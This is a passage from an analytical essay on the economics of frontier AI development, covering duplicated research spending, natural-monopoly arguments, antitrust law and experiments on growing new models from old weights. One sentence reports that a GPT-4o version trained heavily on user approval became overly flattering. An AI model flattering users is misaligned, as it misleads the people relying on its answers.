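| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1,494 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1,503 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | – |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1,495 |
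| Alibaba | – | – | 1,449 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 1,424 |

Epoch AI has no compute estimates for the Chinese companies because it started with the American ones. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) counts the leading Chinese developers as part of the frontier in principle. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, counts only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. A reasonable count for late 2026 is three companies at the frontier, two more American companies with enough compute to reach it, and about half a dozen Chinese companies some months behind.

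Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the market for large AI models, give the formula that turns a difference in rating, Δ, into the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Anthropic's lead of 22 points over OpenAI means that voters prefer its model about 53 percent of the time. In November 2024 the first and fourth companies were 54 points apart, which meant that voters preferred the first company's model 58 percent of the time. The top four have therefore moved closer together, though Stanford HAI overstates the similarity when it calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable". Most chat requests are too easy to separate strong models, and companies may tune their models to the leaderboard. Harder tests show larger differences, such as the twofold gap in time horizon between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

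Outsiders know less about how similar the data and methods are. All the companies can use the public web, but Google also has YouTube, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI has posts from X. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most developers published their model designs quite freely. They have since stopped, so the best clue to their methods is timing. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all using large-scale reinforcement learning.

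OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. It split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, and the same split would put about $25 billion into research and training in 2026. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and $9.74 billion on all research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Google and Meta fund their AI development from much larger budgets, so their AI costs are hard to separate.

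### How much a shared effort would save

Suppose that five companies each spend $10 billion a year on developing models, and that a fifth of it, $2 billion, goes on final training runs. If they shared one final run and kept everything else separate, they would save four runs, or $8 billion out of $50 billion. If they shared all their research as well, they would save $40 billion. The difference between these figures depends on how much of the experimental work is the same at every company:

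saving = (n − 1) × S × (f + (1 − f) × d)

Here n is the number of companies, S is what each one spends, f is the share of S that goes to final runs, and d is the share of experiment spending that repeats other companies' work.

| Overlap between experiments (d) | Saving if final runs take 20% | Saving if final runs take 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| A quarter | $16 billion | $13 billion |
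| Half | $24 billion | $22 billion |
| Complete | $40 billion | $40 billion |

The last column is closer to the share OpenAI actually devoted to final runs in 2024. With so little going to final runs, companies would save hardly anything by sharing only those runs.

Nobody outside the companies can measure d. The companies copy one another quickly, which shows that they investigate many of the same ideas. But counting shared ideas exaggerates the money wasted, because the second company to reach a result usually pays less than the first. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. If one company spends $1 billion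 to discover a method and four others spend $100 million each to reproduce it, the duplicated spending is $400 million.

The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax are evidence on the other side. Denain and Wu found that both companies spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, although they are behind the frontier. They may have been repeating experiments whose results the leaders had kept secret or trying ideas of their own, and the totals would be the same in either case.

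Companies that pooled their budgets would probably spend the savings on a larger training run. Five companies that had each budgeted $2 billion for a final run could together pay for one run five times as large, which matches the industry's recent yearly growth in training compute. This one-time increase would lower the reducible loss by about 8 percent, using the illustrative exponent of 0.05 from earlier.

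A merger of all five developers would also leave most of the world's AI spending unaffected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that they use much of their share to answer customers' questions.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two companies would produce Q₁ and Q₂ that add up to Q, the condition is

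C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

When developing a model has a large fixed cost, one company can likely serve the whole market for less than several could. If development costs $10 billion and answering all the world's requests costs $20 billion, one company could do everything for $30 billion, while five that each develop a model would need $70 billion. The fixed cost matters less as the market grows. If answering requests costs $200 billion, one company needs $210 billion and five need $250 billion, which is only 19 percent more.

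Korinek and Vipra were worried because the fixed cost is rising so fast, and as it rises, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. Suppose that customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that staying at the frontier costs each company $10 billion a year. The market can then support six companies. If the cost of staying at the frontier grows 3.5-fold each year while the $60 billion margin only doubles each year, the market can support three companies after one year and only one after two.

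They acknowledged that the market would grow too, but could not tell which would grow faster. So far OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue has mostly kept ahead of training costs, though Anthropic's slower third quarter shows that this may not continue.

*The Intelligence Consolidation*, an essay on AI investment, makes a similar argument from the history of chipmaking. The cost of a chip factory used to double about every four years, and fewer and fewer companies could afford to build one. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers made chips that were advanced for the time. By 2020, only three could make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC now has about two thirds of the market.

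The essay estimates that a frontier training run in 2028 will cost about $19 billion, 300 times as much as GPT-4's, and will need a data center costing $152 billion to $304 billion. To pay the upper figure, Microsoft would need all its cash and four years of free cash flow (what its business brings in after investment). The essay concludes that only a few developers will survive if scaling remains worthwhile. Investors have been more willing to fund developers than this conclusion suggests. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to buy more than $500 billion of compute, and at least three other American companies were still building frontier-scale data centers. But promises to spend money over many years don't show that all five companies can earn it back.

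#### Will one company pull away?

Korinek and Vipra also examined how a market can tip towards one seller, as the markets for web search and social media did. They thought that network effects, where each new user makes a product more useful to the others, would be weak for AI models. They gave more weight to users' reluctance to switch and to the data that companies collect from users.

Customers' reluctance to switch has not protected the early leader. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, both selling OpenAI's GPT-4, took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic's share was too small to list separately. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reportedly passed OpenAI's. Consumers may be more loyal than businesses, though. Most people use one chatbot, just as they use one search engine, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. One company could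 come to dominate the consumer market while the business market remains competitive.

User data seems to matter less than it did. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, which requires well-designed tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI even made one version of GPT-4o worse by training it too heavily on what users liked, which made its responses overly flattering.

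The most serious possibility is what Korinek and Vipra called an intelligence feedback loop, in which the leading company's models speed up its research so much that no rival can catch up. In 2024 this was mostly a forecast. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the loop has begun, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

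The loop seems to be running at two companies, and neither is far ahead. On Anthropic's own index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores only three points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. However, comparing public models can understate a lead, since the best unreleased Claude model scores seven points higher than Fable 5.2. Data from a few more generations of models should show whether the gap is growing.

#### The fast-follower argument

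Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, mainly because companies just behind the frontier can catch up cheaply. They say that, because of scaling laws, a model trained with much less compute is only somewhat worse than the best one, and that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months.

They compare this to the railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a second company could soon have built a rival line for a fraction of what the first one cost. The second line would still have been wasteful in a narrow sense, but the waste would eventually have been small enough for even slightly better service to justify it.

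The argument works well for companies that copy last year's models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a scale that only GPT-4 had reached two years earlier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Most of the later models should cost far less than the first, so companies will probably duplicate less spending than the number of models implies.

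The leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train their models at the same time, before the price has fallen, so each pays the full price. The savings available to followers therefore don't reduce the $50 billion in the example above.

Goldstein and Salib also understate the fixed cost. They compare the cost of training GPT-5, about $1 billion, with the $5 billion cost of running OpenAI's models and the company's $13 billion in revenue, and conclude that fixed costs do not shut competitors out. But research compute alone probably cost OpenAI about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent 60 percent of its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026. If an identical rival had taken half of that revenue, each company would have had $8.2 billion in revenue and spent $9.7 billion on research and development.

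One argument about DeepSeek is that, once someone has done the research, anyone can train a model as good as DeepSeek's V3 for about $5 million. That is true of a model whose design is public, but frontier companies no longer publish their designs.

Events since then support the essay's claim about timing better than its claim about cost. The essay put followers about six months behind in general, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. But followers have not caught up, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one on the Arena leaderboard rose from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026. Epoch AI also doubts that copying and training on rivals' outputs can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

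The evidence therefore points to a market with room for a few leaders and many followers. No company has a secure monopoly, and fixed costs are high enough to leave some doubt about how many leaders can last.

### Racing and trying different things

High fixed costs would be less wasteful if each company's money bought a separate chance of discovering something. Suppose a new training method would be worth $100 billion, and each attempt to find it costs $10 billion and has an independent 20% chance of success. Suppose also that the companies that succeed split the $100 billion equally. If n companies try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

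| Companies trying | Chance of success | Value added by the last company | Expected prize for each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 2 | 36% | $16.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 4 | 59% | $10.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 5 | 67% | $8.2 billion | $13.4 billion |
| 8 | 83% | $4.2 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 9 | 87% | $3.4 billion | $9.6 billion |

The fourth company adds slightly more value than the $10 billion it spends, and the fifth adds less, so four companies would be best. But each company decides whether to enter based on its own expected prize, which stays above $10 billion until a ninth company joins. Eight companies would therefore enter, and the extra four would mostly win prizes that another company would have won without them.

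In this example, the later companies would be worth more to society than the table shows if customers gained more from the method than they paid for it. The result would also change if all the companies tried the same thing, because they would succeed or fail together. Five companies would then have the same 20 percent chance of success as one, but would spend five times as much. Overlap between experiments therefore weakens the case for having many companies, because it increases duplicated spending and reduces the benefit of several attempts.

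Goldstein and Salib think companies' attempts to build frontier models differ enough to be worth the duplicated effort. They argue that even leading researchers disagree deeply about the way forward, so the only way to learn who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though, in 2017, Google had just invented the Transformer and had more money and computers than any start-up.

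A single large company could in principle run five different research programmes and share the results among them, but the same managers would choose all five, which can matter a lot. For example, OpenAI's base models stalled while Anthropic's kept improving, but OpenAI was first with reasoning models. If either had been the only frontier developer, its weakness would have held back the whole field.

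Competition also speeds up releases and lowers prices. OpenAI released seven updates in the twenty months after GPT-4, several of them shortly after a rival took first place on the leaderboard. During that time it cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent. Korinek and Vipra report that many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

Prices that low would raise the problem of who pays for research. Goldstein and Salib draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. According to their work, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from success. Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's market, with about four leaders and many followers some months behind, may be close to that level of competition.

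Their own scenario for 2045, which they call plausible, is hard to reconcile with this. In it, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1 percent as profit, because prices hardly exceed the cost of running the models. Prices that low would leave little to pay for the next frontier model. Anthropic's profitable second quarter suggests that the leading companies are not in that position yet.

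Researchers who change jobs carry some knowledge between companies, which makes separate efforts less wasteful. *The Intelligence Consolidation* contrasts AI with financial trading, where contracts can stop people from joining a competitor for three years. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce such contracts. A company can therefore learn roughly what its rivals have tried without repeating all of it, but its rivals also learn about its discoveries sooner.

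### Mergers, rentals and shared projects

Several smaller companies have already stopped competing to build frontier models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in all three deals.

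These deals saved less duplicated work than they might seem to. None of the three start-ups was among the leaders, and Microsoft went on to build its own models, including MAI-Thinking-1. New companies have also entered the field, including xAI, which was founded in March 2023 and reached third place on the leaderboard within 17 months. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Parekh lists a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, worth more than $3.3 trillion, among the news of late November 2026. That merger gives xAI a richer parent without reducing the number of AI developers.

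Licensing a rival's model saves the most money, because the buyer avoids both the experiments and the final training run. Microsoft sold products based on GPT-4 for years before it had a comparable model. But the buyer depends on a competitor for its most important component, which may be why Microsoft began developing its own models.

Companies find it easier to share hardware than research. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute, or $15 billion a year. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. Such deals put idle chips to use and help a developer with too few customers to pay for its data centers, but the companies still do their research separately.

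Trading firms in the United States have gone further. Towers that send prices by microwave between Chicago and New Jersey give a small advantage in speed, and the best sites are scarce. Most of the big firms rely on three networks instead of each building its own, and they compete on their trading strategies. An AI equivalent would be several companies paying for one base model and each doing its own post-training. In the example above, that would save at most $8 billion of the $50 billion, and each company would give up any advantage from having a better base model than its competitors.

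Some legal scholars would let one company dominate and have the government regulate its prices and quality, as it does with many electricity suppliers. That would remove the duplication. Goldstein and Salib call this approach a disaster for a field that changes so quickly, because officials would have to decide which improvements to pay for when even experts disagree.

They are also doubtful about a public developer that competes with the leading companies. It would need the same scarce chips and researchers, at a time when Meta was rumoured to be offering engineers $100 million. Government money might also replace private investment. They would support a public project with a goal that companies are unlikely to pursue, because it would add to total spending and duplicate little of the companies' work.

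Governments could instead require companies to disclose their research results and model designs, which Korinek and Vipra suggest as a way to stop one company from pulling away. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) shows how such a rule can backfire. In its mathematical model, the leading developer keeps its technology partly closed so that a second company can't enter profitably, then charges a monopoly price. Forcing the leader to open up brings in the second company, but society is better off only if the gain from having two sellers is larger than the second company's cost of entry. That condition is hard to meet when entry costs billions, and openness would also reduce the reward for making the next discovery.

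### What antitrust law allows

American law does not forbid competitors to do research together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. For joint research, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, as the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture also face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust case over it.

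A joint training run by the five leading American developers would be hard to defend even under that test, because it would include nearly every American company that could offer a competing model. A shared record of failed experiments would be easier to justify and would reduce the most expensive duplication, but companies may not want to contribute to it, because knowing what doesn't work gives them an advantage.

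The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A merger between any two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be an obvious target for enforcement. This helps to explain why large companies have preferred to hire a start-up's staff and license its technology rather than buy the company. Some regulators suspected that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a disguised takeover. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into the big cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

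The antitrust question has become urgent because AI companies are cooperating on safety. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Sharing safety test results carries little legal risk, but agreeing to develop models more slowly carries much more because it could count as limiting output. Amodei had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation.

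Yildirim reports that the companies' worries about antitrust law have made many people suspicious of their motives. There is an economic reason for the suspicion, because a joint slowdown would let every participant spend less on its next model and earn money from the current one for longer, whether or not it made anyone safer. A speed limit set by law, as Amodei later proposed, would affect the companies' finances in much the same way. But it would not require an agreement among them, and legislators would decide how strict it was.

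## Experiments on starting a new model from an old one

Companies can avoid repeating one another's work only by cooperating, which competition law restricts. But a company can reuse its own work without anyone's permission, for example by starting a new model from an old one's weights.

Researchers have tested several ways to start a new model from an old one, and most save compute. The reported savings depend on how long the old model trained, how long the new one trains, and whether the researchers counted the compute used to train the old model.

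### How to start from old weights

The simplest method is continued pretraining, in which the developer keeps training the old model on new text, such as a large collection of code, without changing the model's size. Training on new text can overwrite what the model learned before, so developers often mix in some of the old text, a practice called replay. They also have to reset the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually keep it high for most of a run and lower it at the end so that the weights settle. Raising it again makes the loss worse for a while before it improves.

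Model growth can enlarge the old model by copying its layers. If the old model has layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, stacking puts a copy of the whole model on top, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4. Interposition puts each copy next to its original, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. Either way, some layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the enlarged model doesn't behave exactly like the old one.

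A developer can also widen each layer without changing the model's output. *Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. Suppose a unit in the old model multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 6 and passes on 18. The widened model has two copies of the input and two copies of the unit. If all four connecting weights are 3, each copy of the unit passes on 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 18, as before. In the paper's tests, most of the copies became different from each other during training. If they had stayed identical, the extra capacity would have been wasted.

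*Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* describes a method that learns a formula for converting a small model's weights into starting weights for a large one. The method saved up to 50 percent of the compute needed to train the large model from scratch.

Upcycling turns a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts. The developer copies one block of each layer many times to make the experts, adds an untrained router to choose a few experts for each token, and continues training. In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) cites Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, which started as a dense model with 1.8 billion weights and matched a dense model with 7 billion weights at about a quarter of the training cost. Reuse explains only part of that saving, because mixtures of experts are usually cheaper to train than dense models of the same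 quality.

### Savings that include the old model's cost

*Stacking Your Transformers* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known tests of stacking. The team first enlarged a model from 400 million to 1.1 billion weights in eight ways, four that added layers and four that widened them. Stacking worked best, and none of the widening methods beat training from scratch.

They then tried stacking at 7 billion weights. They trained a model with a quarter of the final number of layers on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it and continued training. The stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached after 300 billion. Du and colleagues report this as a speed-up of 54.6 percent, which is easy to mistake for the share of compute saved:

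speed-up = (compute from scratch / compute with growth) − 1 = 300/194 − 1 ≈ 55%

saving = 1 − (compute with growth / compute from scratch) = 1 − 194/300 ≈ 35%

So stacking took about 35 percent less compute, counting the compute used to train the small model. Training the small model took only as much compute as training the large one on 2.5 billion tokens.

The advantage may shrink in longer runs. When Du and colleagues trained a model of 410 million weights on 750 billion tokens, the saving fell from 35 percent at 400 billion tokens to 24 percent at 700 billion. Extrapolating the trend, they expected stacking to help even after 8 trillion tokens. They acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because they planned for very long runs but stopped when more urgent jobs needed the computers, before the learning rate had finished falling.

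*InfiX-V1* (2026) avoids that problem. The developer, InfiX AI, lowered the learning rate fully at several points in each run and compared the losses there. It fitted one curve to models trained from scratch and one to models that it had enlarged by stacking, with C as training compute:

from scratch: L = 2.426 × C^(−0.0597)

stacked: L = 2.394 × C^(−0.0597)

The stacked model needs about 20 percent less compute to reach the same loss, since (2.394/2.426)^(1/0.0597) is about 0.80. This includes the compute used to train the small model. But InfiX AI required both curves to have the same exponent, which fixes the saving at the same percentage at every scale, so the fit can't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks in larger runs.

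Adding experts helped much less than adding layers. In a test model with 16 billion weights, extra layers raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points at equal compute, and a modest increase in the number of experts raised it by 0.7.

InfiX AI used both methods to grow InfiX-V1 in four steps to 209 billion weights, of which 14 billion are active for each token. The resulting base model outperformed DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. InfiX AI says its model delivers about eight times as much "intelligence per compute" as the best competing model. That comparison also reflects differences in data and design, so the 20 percent figure is a better guide to how much growth contributes.

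In all these experiments, researchers enlarged the small model early. Du and colleagues found that a small model trained on only 1 billion tokens was a useful starting point, while stacking an untrained one gave no benefit. For a model of 7 billion weights and a budget of 10²² operations, the rule they fitted to their results puts the best time to grow at about 22 billion tokens. Meta trained its similarly sized Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. A company that wants to reuse a finished product would therefore start from a model trained on far more data than a company that plans to grow a model from the outset.

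### Whether to count the old model

In *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how to reuse models that had already trained for a long time. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion weights on about 600 billion tokens. They then nearly doubled its number of layers, bringing it to 35 billion weights, and trained it on 300 billion more tokens. Finally, they doubled the number of experts, bringing it to 70 billion weights, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens.

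The resulting 70-billion model scored 64.17 percent on a set of benchmarks. A model trained from scratch with the same additional compute scored 57.99 percent, so the first score was 6.18 points, or 10.66 percent, higher. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the 17-billion model. Judging from the lengths of the three stages and the sizes of the models, that was roughly 40 percent of all the compute the 70-billion model needed.

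Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that shows how much the accounting matters. They doubled the size of a 3-billion-weight model at different points in its training and compared the results with a 6-billion-weight model trained from scratch.

| Old model's training before growth | Accuracy with equal additional compute | Accuracy with equal total compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 38.8% | 45.8% |
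| 34 billion tokens | 42.1% | 47.0% |
| 101 billion tokens | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| 201 billion tokens | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| 268 billion tokens | 47.8% | 45.4% |

If the compute used to train the old model is ignored, the most thoroughly trained model available is the best starting point, and here it adds nine points. If that compute is counted, growth adds at most a point and a half, and starting from the longest-trained model is slightly worse than starting from scratch. Wang and colleagues advise using at least the same order of magnitude of compute after growth as before it.

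The most impressive speed-ups in this field don't count the compute used to train the old model. Samragh and colleagues' widened models were 2.2 to 4 times faster to reach the final accuracy of models trained from scratch. In one case they downloaded OLMo-1B, already trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, widened it to 2.9 billion weights and trained it on 250 billion more tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token, training the old model had taken more than three times as much compute as training the widened one.

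An earlier result on upcycling shows the same effect. A dense model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, converted to a mixture of experts, and trained on 0.4 trillion more. It matched a mixture of experts trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion. A developer that already has the dense model therefore avoids 2 trillion tokens of new training, but the total number of tokens is the same.

Whether to count the cost of training the old model depends on the decision. A company that already owns the model can't get that money back, so it should compare only the additional costs of each way to build the next one. Someone planning a whole series of models, or estimating what progress costs the industry, has to include the old model unless the company would have trained it anyway. Frontier developers usually would have, because they sell it. Reusing the old weights then adds almost no cost, so it is reasonable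 to leave the old model's training cost out.

Starting from an old model may save less compute than was used to train it. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) proposes measuring an old model by its "equivalent pre-training compute", the compute that a model trained from scratch on the new data would need to match the old model's loss on that data. If a model took 10²⁴ operations to train but starts on a new collection of code no better than a model trained on that code with 10²² operations, its equivalent pre-training compute for that code is 10²² operations.

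### Why a longer-trained model learns more slowly

The value of a head start also depends on how well the old model goes on learning. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied this in more than 450 runs. They trained small models on web text for different lengths of time. Then they either continued training them on code or mathematics, or enlarged them and continued on web text. One formula fitted all of these cases better than the alternatives they tried:

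L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × ln D₁) + E

- L is the loss at the end, on unseen text of the kind used in the second stage.
- D₁ is the number of tokens on which the old model trained.
- D₂ is the number of tokens in the second stage, after reuse begins.
- E is the irreducible loss, and A sets the overall scale.
- α₁ is how much a longer-trained old model improves the starting point.
- α₂ is how quickly further training would reduce the loss if the old model's history made no difference.
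- α₃ is how much the old model's training slows that down.

In the exponent on D₂, the term α₃ × ln D₁ offsets more of α₂ as D₁ grows, so each further token helps less. The gains disappear when ln D₁ = α₂/α₃. Without the α₃ term, the formula's errors for stacked models were nearly three times as large.

For stacking that doubles a model's size, Liew and Kato give A = 33.394, α₁ = 0.087, α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003, plus a separate term for the number of weights. The formula is very sensitive to α₃, which they print to only one significant digit. For a model enlarged from 0.5 to 1 billion weights, with 37 billion tokens before growth and 148 billion after, the printed values predict a loss of 1.97, but the measured loss was 2.195. Setting α₃ to 0.00327 reproduces that measurement and several others, so the next table uses that value. The table's last two columns give the part of the loss that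 depends on data, A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × ln D₁).

| Old model's training (D₁) | Reduction from doubling D₂ | After 10 billion new tokens | After 1 trillion new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 3.0% | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 100 billion tokens | 2.5% | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 2.0% | 1.56 | 1.37 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 1.5% | 1.52 | 1.38 |

Starting from the longest-trained old model gives the best result when the second stage of training is short and the worst when it is long. On these numbers, the order reverses at about 360 billion new tokens.

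Much of the table is extrapolation, since Liew and Kato's 0.5-billion model trained on at most 74 billion tokens before growth. In their measurements, the curves converged but never clearly crossed. After 148 billion new tokens, the model trained on 74 billion tokens before growth was ahead of the one trained on 9 billion by 0.0083. After 258 billion, its lead was 0.0043. They also trained a much smaller model for far longer relative to its size, on up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but random variation between runs hid any difference.

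The point at which further training achieves nothing is even further off. With α₃ at 0.00327, the old model would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens to reach it, more than ten times the text on the indexed web. With the printed value of 0.003, it would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Liew and Kato expect their formula to break down well before then. The practical problem is that the benefit of further training gradually shrinks before that point.

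Training the old model for longer reduces the effectiveness of further training much less in continued pretraining than in stacking. For code, the fitted α₃ is only 0.001. Increasing the old model's training from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the exponent on D₂ from 0.103 to 0.098, so further training remains nearly as effective.

### When training from scratch wins

A stacked model starts with an advantage, but a model trained from scratch improves faster and can overtake it. In Liew and Kato's experiments, this happened at a modest scale. After 148 billion new tokens, their best stacked model with 1 billion weights had a loss of 2.191. Their formula for models trained from scratch gives about 2.15 for the same number of new tokens.

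Liew and Kato find the break-even point by setting D₁ and D₂ equal and calculating when a model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens catches up with the stacked model. With the corrected α₃, the break-even point for the 1-billion-parameter model is roughly 50 billion tokens. The stacked model is better only in shorter runs.

This still leaves out the compute used to train the old model. The old model is half the size, so training it on the same number of tokens takes half as much compute as training the new one. If the developer training from scratch could use that compute too, it could train on 1.5 times as many tokens, and the break-even point would fall to roughly 10 billion.

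Liew and Kato extrapolate that the break-even point is 13 trillion tokens when the old model has 100 billion weights. Their formula implies about 2.6 trillion tokens for an old model with a trillion weights. A company growing a frontier model might well use more tokens than either figure, and training from scratch would then be the better choice.

But neither figure is reliable. Solving the equation with the printed α₃ of 0.003 gives 13 trillion tokens for the 100-billion model, while using 0.00327, which fits the measured losses, gives only a few billion. Raising this one coefficient by less than 10% reduces the result by a factor of several thousand. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the general pattern, that reuse helps most when the second stage is short, than for any particular threshold for frontier models.

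The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Du and colleagues, whose stacked model with 1.1 billion weights was still well ahead after compute equivalent to training on 100 billion tokens. They quadrupled the number of layers rather than doubling it, and grew the model early. They also compared models before the learning rate had finished falling, while Liew and Kato compared them afterwards. Varying only the learning-rate schedule could show how much of the disagreement the schedule explains.

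### Loss of plasticity and attempts to prevent it

Liew and Kato link the slower learning to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn something new after long training on something else. They suggest that long training moves the weights to a place where small changes have large effects, which makes further improvement difficult. In support, they found that longer-trained models had larger gradients in the second stage, meaning that the loss responded more strongly to small changes in the weights.

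That evidence is only a correlation. Liew and Kato also measured the size of the weights and how much the loss fluctuated during training, but neither was clearly related to the old model's history. They limited large gradients, as developers already do in ordinary training, but the slowdown still appeared.

They tried two common remedies for the slowdown, but neither removed it. One was to take a quarter of the second-stage text from the old model's training data. The other was to start from a copy of the old model saved before its learning rate began to fall. In both cases the formula still fitted much better with the α₃ term than without it. Keeping the learning rate low throughout the second stage gave worse results than raising it again.

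Saving a copy before the learning rate falls is still sensible, since it takes almost no extra resources. Wang and colleagues recommend it because the benefit of training the old model longer levelled off once its learning rate had started to fall. They also prefer interposition to stacking for well-trained models, because weights in these models tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones, and interposition preserves that pattern. InfiX AI found no clear benefit from interposition, which would also have disrupted the alternation of two kinds of attention layer in its model.

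Long pretraining can make a model worse at learning in some respects and better in others. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained copies of the model Pythia-1.4B, saved at different points in its pretraining, on reasoning problems that grew harder in stages. A copy from step 100,000 completed stage 24 with about one-ninth of the compute that a copy from step 1,000 needed. The later copy reached stage 57, while the earlier copies stopped at stage 27.

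This result is less at odds with Liew and Kato's than it seems, because their formula also favours a longer-trained model when the second stage is short. Learning one kind of problem takes far less training than pretraining a successor. A company that mainly wants to teach an existing model new skills therefore has less reason to worry about lost plasticity than one that wants to continue pretraining for trillions of tokens.

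Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LOIRE*, grow a model as its training data changes. They train it on five collections in turn, including news, product reviews and biomedical papers, and enlarge it before each new one. The new layers have no effect at first, and their effect grows gradually during training. The current model is also trained to imitate earlier versions of itself, to reduce forgetting. The method saved 29 percent of the compute on average with equal or better results, but the GPT-style models in the comparison had at most about 105 million weights.

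### From small experiments to frontier models

The experiments with careful comparisons are far smaller than frontier training runs. Du and colleagues' run with a 7-billion-weight model took about 10²² operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Liew and Kato estimate that their entire project used about 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with 246 million for Grok 4. Larger examples tell us less about savings. InfiX AI's figure of 20 percent comes from a separate series of test models. Shravan grew a dense model of 1.78 billion weights into a mixture of experts with 120 billion, using single machines with eight GPUs. This shows that large growth is possible on little hardware, but the report describes Shravan's experience without a controlled comparison or benchmark scores.

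Shravan also describes a method that failed to scale. To save memory, the project kept most weights compressed and trained small add-on matrices, which it periodically merged into the main weights. The merging worked in models with fewer than 1 billion weights but made training diverge at 120 billion, so Shravan abandoned it. Some other mistakes were harder to notice because the loss looked plausible while the enlarged model was losing something it had learned.

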